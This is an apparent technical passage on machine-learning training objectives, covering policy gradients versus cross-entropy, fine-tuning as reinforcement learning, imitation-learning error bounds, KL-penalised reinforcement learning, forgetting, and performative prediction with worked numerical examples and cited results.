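This is the policy-gradient formula. To estimate the right-hand side, we let the network act, record the rewards, and average the gradients of the log-probabilities, weighted by the rewards. The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the reward can be a binary score for right or wrong.

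Cross-entropy training works from demonstrations instead, which are actions $a^*$ that a person or another model took. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$, also called log loss, and gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a^*) \sim \mu}\big[\, 1 \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) \,\big].$$

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example responses, as the special case of reinforcement learning in which every positive reward is 1 and the data distribution does not depend on the model. Since every example gets the same reward, an excellent response and a mediocre one count equally.

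The two expressions differ in where the actions come from. If actions are sampled from the model, with a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration and 0 otherwise, a match happens with probability $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$, so the average update is $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$. If the model gives a demonstrated action a probability of 0.01, the average update is one hundredth the size of the cross-entropy update for that action.

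### One observation, two possible cases

This difference can change which policy is best. Suppose one observation arises from case A 70% of the time and from case B 30% of the time, and the network must say which case it is. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to "A". The expected log loss is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p),$$

and its derivative is zero at $p = 0.7$. If the network instead earns 1 for each correct answer, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is largest at $p = 1$.

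| | Log loss | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probabilities of "A" and "B" | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 and 0 |
| Correct answers when the network samples from its probabilities | 58% | 70% |
| Expected log loss | 0.61 | infinite |

The policy trained on log loss answers correctly less often when it samples, because it says "B" 30% of the time. It would also score 70% if a developer always took its most probable answer. Log loss treats the pair of probabilities as the action and scores it as a forecast, and the optimal forecast is 0.7 and 0.3. The reward scores only the answer given, so training on it produces a policy that no longer carries any sign of the 30% chance of being wrong.

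For language models, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* describes log-loss training as cloning the demonstrator's distribution of actions. A good clone earns nearly the demonstrator's reward, but this is guaranteed only if the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. In this example, the labeller could tell A from B, which no policy that sees only the observation can do, so even a perfect fit to the data does worse than the labeller.

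### How one update changes other answers

A network uses the same weights in every situation, so changing them to improve one answer can change others. If it stored a separate answer for each situation, minimising the average loss would mean choosing each answer independently. For example, a linear policy with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ starts with both weights at zero and trains on the input $(1,0)$ with target 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, and a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to $(0.5, 0)$.

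| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), trained | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,1), not trained | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0,1), not trained | 0 | 0 |

The output for $(1,1)$ has moved as far as the output for the trained input, although no example said anything about it. In general, one update on input $x$ with target $y$ changes the output for another input $x'$ by

$$\eta\,\big(y - w^\top x\big)\; x^\top x'.$$

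In a nonlinear network, the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights replace $x$ and $x'$, and the formula holds for small steps.

If training continues on the same example, the weights approach $(1,0)$ and the output for $(1,1)$ approaches 1. The policies with weights $(1,-1)$ and $(1,5)$ have the same loss on the example as $(1,0)$, but they output 0 and 6 for the untrained input $(1,1)$. Gradient descent approaches $(1,0)$ because the second weight starts at zero and its gradient is always zero. If the second weight had started at 5, the weights would have approached $(1,5)$ instead.

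Training scores the network's whole way of responding across situations. A situation that makes up a millionth of the data has a weight of one millionth in the average score, and the network's response there may depend mostly on updates made for other inputs.

### Comparing candidates and adjusting one

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try any candidate and get feedback on its quality. Earlier trials do not change how good later candidates are, and only the final choice counts. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path, and each move affects which options remain. Demski places stochastic gradient descent firmly on the selection side, even though its feedback is noisy. A developer can run it for millions of steps before it produces anything useful, because only the end result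 matters.

Gradient descent nonetheless differs from a search that evaluates candidates. Such a search could measure the loss of a thousand sets of weights and keep the best, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set. In the earlier double-well loss, a search that tried a point near the bottom of each well would choose the deeper one, but gradient descent started on the shallow side never evaluates the deeper well.

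Demski explains this by comparing local search to a controller working inside a search. All the options remain available in principle, but the algorithm considers only small modifications of the one it has. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. That seems right for training. When we ask how well the final network performs on new data, we treat the run as a selection process with one output. Finding which weights a run reaches from a given start requires following its path, as in the sections that treated weights as a state.

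### Random networks that happen to fit

Many policies fitted the data equally well in the linear example, and large networks have far more such policies. One way to study which of them gradient descent finds is to compare it with literal selection, where we draw weights at random, discard every draw that fails to fit the training data, and see which functions remain.

In the linear example, the two procedures agree exactly. Suppose both starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Random filtering keeps only draws whose first weight is 1, and the second weights in those draws still have the original normal distribution. The procedures disagree if the training input is $(1,1)$ and the second weight's standard deviation is three times the first's. Gradient descent then gives average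 weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$, while filtering gives $(0.1, 0.9)$.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for neural networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. The distribution that remains after filtering is the Bayesian posterior, with the randomly initialised network as the prior. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They did this a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping once the network made no training errors. They then recorded the labels each trained network gave to 100 test images and counted each distinct list of labels as one function. Almost none of a million random networks would fit the training set, so instead of filtering they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact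 for infinitely wide networks.

About $10^{30}$ lists of labels, each representing a different function, are compatible with perfect training accuracy. The same few tens of these functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and the posterior. A function's probability under training was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. Average test error was 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, a convolutional network on clothing images and a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that the bias towards functions that generalise is mainly present in the architecture before training, rather than produced by gradient descent.

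The agreement is approximate. About 2.3% of the training runs in the main experiment ended on functions that never appeared in a million draws from the posterior. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of the probability under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the tiny steps caused this, which would mean that the learning rate has some effect on which function a run finds. They also cite contrary evidence from Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who approximated the posterior of finite-width networks directly and found a larger gap in performance between it and networks trained with gradient descent.

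Theory also gives no general reason to expect a match. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that minibatch noise would make the weights sample a posterior if the noise had a suitable scale and were equally strong in every direction and at every point. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) obtains an approximate posterior by tuning a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around an optimum. Both papers concern how the weights move within a run, whereas Mingard and colleagues compare functions across many runs that stop as soon as they fit the training data.

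The experiments also cover only two-way classification and use at most 100 test examples, because larger test sets would produce too many different functions to count. Two networks that agree on 100 digits could still differ on other inputs. Developers of language models do not normally train to zero error, so the finding is at best a hypothesis for those models.

### Where the word "selection" fits

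"Selection" accurately describes the filter that Mingard and colleagues use as their comparison, and what developers do when they train several networks and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. It also fairly summarizes the outcome of a successful run, since such a run does not end with a policy that fits the data badly.

The word "select" is misleading if it suggests that training compares all possible policies and keeps the best. A policy with lower loss may exist that training never evaluates, so the fact that training produced one policy does not show that it was better than the others. The word can also wrongly suggest that every trait of the final policy is there because it lowered the loss. In the linear example, the second weight keeps its starting value and helps determine the output for $(1,1)$, although the training loss never depended on that weight. A trait can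 also be a side effect of updates that lowered the loss elsewhere. Whether a policy selected for low loss also pursues low loss is a separate question.

### Fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

If cross-entropy training has the form of a policy gradient, a developer might improve it by bringing it closer to reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from data that a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated and somebody then filtered, so that good responses have reward 1 and the rest 0. Because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

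$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R \log \pi_\theta\big] + \text{constant}.$$

Up to constants, supervised fine-tuning on the good responses maximises the right-hand side. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward, but the bound is exact only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and loosens as the model moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

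Supervised fine-tuning on filtered successes can improve a policy without making it optimal, as a choice between two levers shows. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the right lever always gives 1. A reference policy pulls each equally often, and the filter keeps only the successes, which contain twice as many right pulls as left. Fine-tuning copies these proportions, so the new policy pulls right two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the reference policy and 1 for always pulling right.

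Their remedy weights each example by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $q$ is a delayed copy of the policy in training. If we refit the policy completely each time before updating $q$, the probability of pulling left goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and on towards zero. The weighting works because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ records how often each lever was tried, which we cannot infer from the filtered data alone. The weighting can fail if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is wrong. Suppose the reference policy had pulled left 80% of the time and the developer assumed an even split. The successes would contain twice as many left pulls as right, and the weighted method would converge on the worse lever.

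This matters for their language-model experiment, because they had no access to the model that wrote the training examples and used the starting model in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 64.1% compared with 60.6%, and on the easier MATH500 the two methods were nearly equal. They limited the size of the weights to keep training stable, so the method that produced these scores is also milder than the one that solves the lever problem.

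Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, change the weighting in a different way. They rewrite the cross-entropy gradient as an expectation over responses drawn from the model. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration, and each match is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$ to offset how rarely the model produces it. They attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to this factor. *GFT* (2026) derives the same expression and describes supervised fine-tuning as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with very sparse rewards and high variance.

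The variance arises only in the rewritten formula, where the model has to sample the demonstration by chance. It would rarely do so, and each success would produce a huge update. In practice, the training algorithm takes the demonstration directly from the data, so every example counts once and the factor is never computed. The diagnosis is right, however, that cross-entropy gives improbable actions far more influence than a reward for matching the demonstration would.

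Dynamic fine-tuning, proposed by Wu and colleagues, removes that extra influence by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives the token. Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the update raises the probability of the demonstrated token instead of its logarithm. In the 70/30 example, this would select "A" every time. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on 100,000 worked solutions.

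| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

These are large gains for a one-line change, but the models answered by sampling from their own probabilities. Under sampling, a policy that concentrates on its most likely answer does better even without any new information about which answer is correct, as in the 70/30 example, where accuracy rises from 58% to 70%. Comparing the two models when both always choose their most probable token would show how much of the gain remains.

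The derivation also justifies less than it appears to, because it applies to whole responses, while the version that works weights each token separately. Wu and colleagues introduced the per-token weighting for numerical stability. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, about $10^{-23}$ for 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. Weighting by this joint probability left the smallest Qwen model at 15.8%, no better than before training.

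On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Facts the model has not learned start with a low probability, so dynamic fine-tuning's weighting nearly removes them from training. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary fine-tuning for teaching new facts.

On a third reading, the fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers rewards from demonstrated behaviour. Further training on the recovered rewards improved the models on instruction-following tests. The same loss can therefore correspond to a reward for exact matches, a reward for passing a filter, or a separate reward for each token. Each reading has suggested a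 training method, but the loss alone does not determine which reward, if any, the resulting policy was "selected for".

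## What changes when a network's outputs affect the data it meets?

A network learning from a fixed dataset does not influence its next input, but an agent or text generator in use does. Its mistakes can lead to situations the dataset did not cover, so a low average error on the dataset is weaker evidence that it will perform well.

### Text generation as a control problem

When a language model generates text, the state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the network is the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. The dynamics are very simple, since the new token just joins the end of the text:

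$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

The cost can arise at every token or only at the end, for example if all that matters is whether the final answer is correct.

Suppose a pre-training document contains the line "7 × 8 = 56" and the model predicts 54. The model incurs a loss on that token, but its next prediction is still conditioned on the document's 56. If the model writes 54 when generating text, its next prediction is conditioned on 54 instead. Documents with correct arithmetic contain few examples of how to continue after such an error, or how to notice and correct it.

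### Why imitation errors can compound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, a task lasts $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert meets, the trained policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, and these probabilities average $\varepsilon$ over the task.

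Until the learner's first mistake, it meets exactly the situations the expert would have met. The probability of at least one mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the worst case is an extra cost of 1 at that step and every later one. Adding up over the $T$ steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t) \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2,$$

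where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, the bound is 4. The extra cost reaches 4 if all the mistakes occur at the first step, where the learner would make a mistake 20% of the time and incur an extra cost of 20 each time. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, the extra cost is about 2, and it still grows roughly with the square of $T$ while $\varepsilon T$ is small.

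Mistakes can compound even when a later mistake can undo an earlier one. For example, suppose a learner has to repeat the previous symbol, 0 or 1, and flips it by accident 1% of the time. In training, the previous symbol is always correct, so the error rate is 1%. When the learner's own output becomes its next input, one flip makes every symbol wrong until a second flip corrects it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen gives 1.9 expected mistakes over 20 symbols and 6.4 over 40.

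### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy by ordinary behaviour cloning. The policy then performs the task, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The algorithm adds these corrections to the dataset, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. If a driving policy drifts towards the kerb, the dataset gains examples of steering away from it, which recordings of an expert driving in the middle of the lane would not contain.

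To see why this can help, let the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert finish the task. Extending the learner's turn by one step changes at most one action, in a situation that the learner itself reached. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner's error rate on its own situations is $\varepsilon$, adding up the $T$ extensions gives

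$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le u\,\varepsilon\, T.$$

For $u = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, this bound is 0.2, compared with 4 for behaviour cloning. Both numbers are upper limits, and the comparison assumes the same error rate in the learner's situations as in the expert's. The learner's situations may be harder or more varied, so an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve there. The lower bound also requires that the expert can recover easily from a wrong action. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as 20, and this bound is also 4.

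DAgger's guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss and roughly $T$ rounds of collection. Under those conditions, at least one of the policies it produces has an error rate in the situations it encounters close to that of the best single policy on all the collected data. Neural networks generally don't have convex losses, but DAgger still did better than earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Its main practical drawback is that an expert has to be available throughout training.

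### Is behaviour cloning really worse?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyses how many demonstrations a learner needs, and finds a much smaller disadvantage for behaviour cloning.

A learner with an average error rate of 1% over $T = 20$ steps might make a single mistake in 20% of the expert's runs, or disagree with the expert at every step in 1% of them. The extra cost can reach 4 in the first case but only 0.2 in the second. The older analysis bounds the error rate for a given number of demonstrations, and this bound is tight when mistakes cluster in a few runs. It then multiplies the rate by $T^2$ to bound the extra cost, which is appropriate when mistakes are spread over many runs. Each bound can be tight, but their worst cases do not occur together.

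Foster and colleagues avoid this by bounding the share of runs that contain any mistake at all. This share is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because the two follow the same path up to their first disagreement. For log loss, the usual training loss for language models, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

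$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task, $T$, does not appear in the formula. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$, as in the better case for DAgger. They also prove that no method improves on this for every set of policies, even if it can question the expert during training.

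The result requires the learner to be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. The number of candidate policies also must not grow with the length of the task, which is plausible for a transformer because it uses the same weights at every token. The expert must also be deterministic, whereas people continue the same text differently at different times. For a stochastic expert, the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Letting the learner query the expert does not remove this limit in general.

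Interaction can still help in some cases. In one example by Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action is very complicated, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that only observes the expert has to learn the complicated action, while DAgger can learn the correction instead.

In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as the task went from 50 to 500 steps, but it did grow with length in the text experiment, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the task rather than to compounding errors, since longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy. Their evidence is that the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length. Weight size is an indirect measure of complexity, so it is unclear how much each explanation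 contributes to the text result.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning with the policy-gradient formula lets a language model learn from its own outputs. Developers often add a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective for a whole response $y$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

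The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta\log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, the reference model cancels:

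$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised to sum to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret this as updating a prior, the reference model, on evidence from the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

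Suppose the reference model answers a question with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ for B | Optimal probability of B | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

If the reference model had never answered B, the probability of B would stay at zero for every positive $\beta$. The formula also holds if the reward favours B by mistake, so a large penalty limits both the damage from a faulty reward and the benefit of a good one.

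For text, we can also derive the best next token. Let $V(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid s]$, where the expectation is over ways the reference model might finish the text $s$. Then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training makes a token with no immediate reward more likely if it leads to higher-reward endings. This effect comes from the planning term, which disappears from supervised learning when the next input does not depend on the last output.

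A trained network may stop well short of this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, a penalty produced a higher proxy reward, the one used in training, than early stopping did, but no higher true reward.

### What on-policy data changes

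On-policy data is data that a model produces itself during training. A model trained on it forgets measurably less of what it could do before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used only a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on unrelated earlier ones.

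With reinforcement learning, performance on the earlier tasks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but reduced performance on the earlier ones much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

Many policies can be equally good at a new task while differing in how far they depart from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this with handwritten digits, where the network had to name any digit of the same parity as the one shown. Suppose a network shown a 4 initially answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. Both of the following policies are always correct:

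| Policy | "4" | "2" | "7" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, filtered for correct answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always "2" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

The filtered policy has the lowest divergence of all correct policies. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, it is also the limit of the penalised optimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a convex set of available policies, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy with the lowest divergence even without an explicit penalty. Supervised fine-tuning fits whatever labels it is given, so it produces the second policy if every label is "2".

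In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the network forgot about a separate clothing task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 for a quadratic fit. The best measure of change in the weights reached only 0.58. For the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model, but the theorem concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which predicted forgetting slightly less well. The two can differ greatly. For example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite for both policies in the table because they never answer "7".

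Reinforcement learning also pushes probability away from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not do, and Lai and colleagues had credited this for the reduced forgetting. On the science questions, however, Shenfeld and colleagues found that an on-policy method using only correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while an offline method that included wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the data therefore mattered more than the negative examples. In the digit task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Both on-policy training and well-chosen offline labels can therefore lead to a nearby solution.

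Nobody has yet explained why a large divergence on a new task should damage performance on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier models. A later paper, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), also reports their main finding, that on-policy methods cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks that have demonstrations but no reward. A copy of the model that has read a demonstration acts as the teacher, and the student learns from it on outputs the student generates. This resembles DAgger, with the better-informed copy in place of the human expert. The method achieved higher accuracy on new tasks than supervised fine-tuning and caused substantially less forgetting. However, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) still describes nearly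 seamless learning without forgetting as a claim made for such methods.

### Predictions that change outcomes

A model can also change its data through people's reactions to its predictions. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from using a model with weights $\theta$, and define the performative risk as

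$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The weights now appear in both the loss and the data distribution. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model induces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model induces than the first model has on the data it induces.

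One of their examples shows the difference. Let $X$ be 1 for risky applicants and −1 for safe ones, in equal numbers. The model predicts a default probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the actual probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \kappa\theta X$, where $\kappa$ measures the influence of the prediction. Under squared error, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\kappa)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\kappa)$. With $\mu = \kappa = 0.2$, the results are:

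| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted default rate, risky applicants | Actual rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if predictions had no influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Repeatedly retraining on the latest data moves $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, and towards the stable value of 0.25, where the predictions are exactly right. The optimal model's predictions overstate the differences in risk between applicants. This makes risky applicants default more often and safe ones less often, so outcomes become easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error in the predictions.

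Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data does not respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions the stable and optimal models are close together, but in general they can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

An extreme case is a completely self-fulfilling forecast, where predicting that a bank will fail with probability $p$ makes it fail with probability $p$. Every forecast then matches the actual probability, but its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can be well calibrated on the data it induces and still have the highest possible performative risk.

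The error in this example is zero both when the bank is certain to survive and when it is certain to fail, so minimising it does not favour survival. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) makes the same point about losses that measure only accuracy, and notes that a different loss can include the quality of the outcome.

### Which kinds of training reward influence over the data

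Changing $\theta$ affects the performative risk by changing both the prediction error on the current data and the data itself. Ordinary gradient descent accounts for only the first effect, because it treats each batch of data as given. At the stable model in the loan example, the first effect is zero, so training stops there, even though a slightly larger $\theta$ would lower the performative risk by making defaults more predictable.

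Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods respond to the second effect. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the training method would not teach that behaviour even with unlimited experience.

In one supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops being random at the next step. Such a prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and later reduces it by the variance of the first number. Stochastic gradient descent passed the test by keeping its predictions near zero, since the gradient of the current loss does not include the later reduction.

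Adding population-based training changed the result. This algorithm runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own future data easier had lower losses when the algorithm compared them, so it copied them. With large populations, learners often predicted above 0.5, although each one still used ordinary gradient descent on the current loss between comparisons.

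The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but constant cooperation earns more per step than constant defection. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should defect, and a simple policy-gradient agent did. Adding population-based training again produced frequent cooperation, particularly with large populations and short intervals between comparisons. A different outer algorithm, which optimised the sum of rewards over several steps, also produced cooperation.

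Even without an outer algorithm, a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its defections follow another defection, with a reward of −0.5, and most of its cooperative actions follow another cooperative action, with a reward of 0. It therefore values cooperation more than defection, or about equally, even though it gives no weight to future rewards.

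To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence went to another. This reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in most of these tests. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected whether they returned. In that simulation, population-based training made click predictions more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%.

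Krueger and colleagues built these effects into their simulation, so it cannot show how large they are on a real platform. But the selection step resembles a common practice. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of a recommender performed best over a month of use may favour versions that made their users more predictable, even if it trained each version on a fixed dataset.

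## What does a low training loss guarantee about behaviour?

A low average loss limits how often a network can do badly on inputs drawn from the data distribution. It does not determine which inputs the network does badly on, and it places almost no limit on behaviour on inputs that the distribution rarely or never produces. Networks with the same loss can therefore behave differently in use, and which one a developer gets depends on details of training that the loss does not measure.

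### How often a near-optimal policy can go wrong

As before, let $c(x,a)$ be the expected loss of output $a$ on input $x$. The best possible policy chooses the output with the lowest expected loss for each input separately. The excess of a network $\pi$ on input $x$ is

$$e(x) = c(x,\pi(x)) - \min_a c(x,a),$$

which is never negative. Let $\varepsilon$ be its average over the data distribution. If a share $s$ of inputs has an excess above $\delta$, those inputs alone contribute more than $s\delta$ to the average, and no other input can offset this. Hence

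$$\mathbb{P}\big[e(x) > \delta\big] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 1$, at most 1% of inputs can have an excess above 1. For a language model trained on log loss, an excess of 1 is a substantial error. Where the text allows only one next token, an excess of 1 means the model gives that token a probability of 37%.

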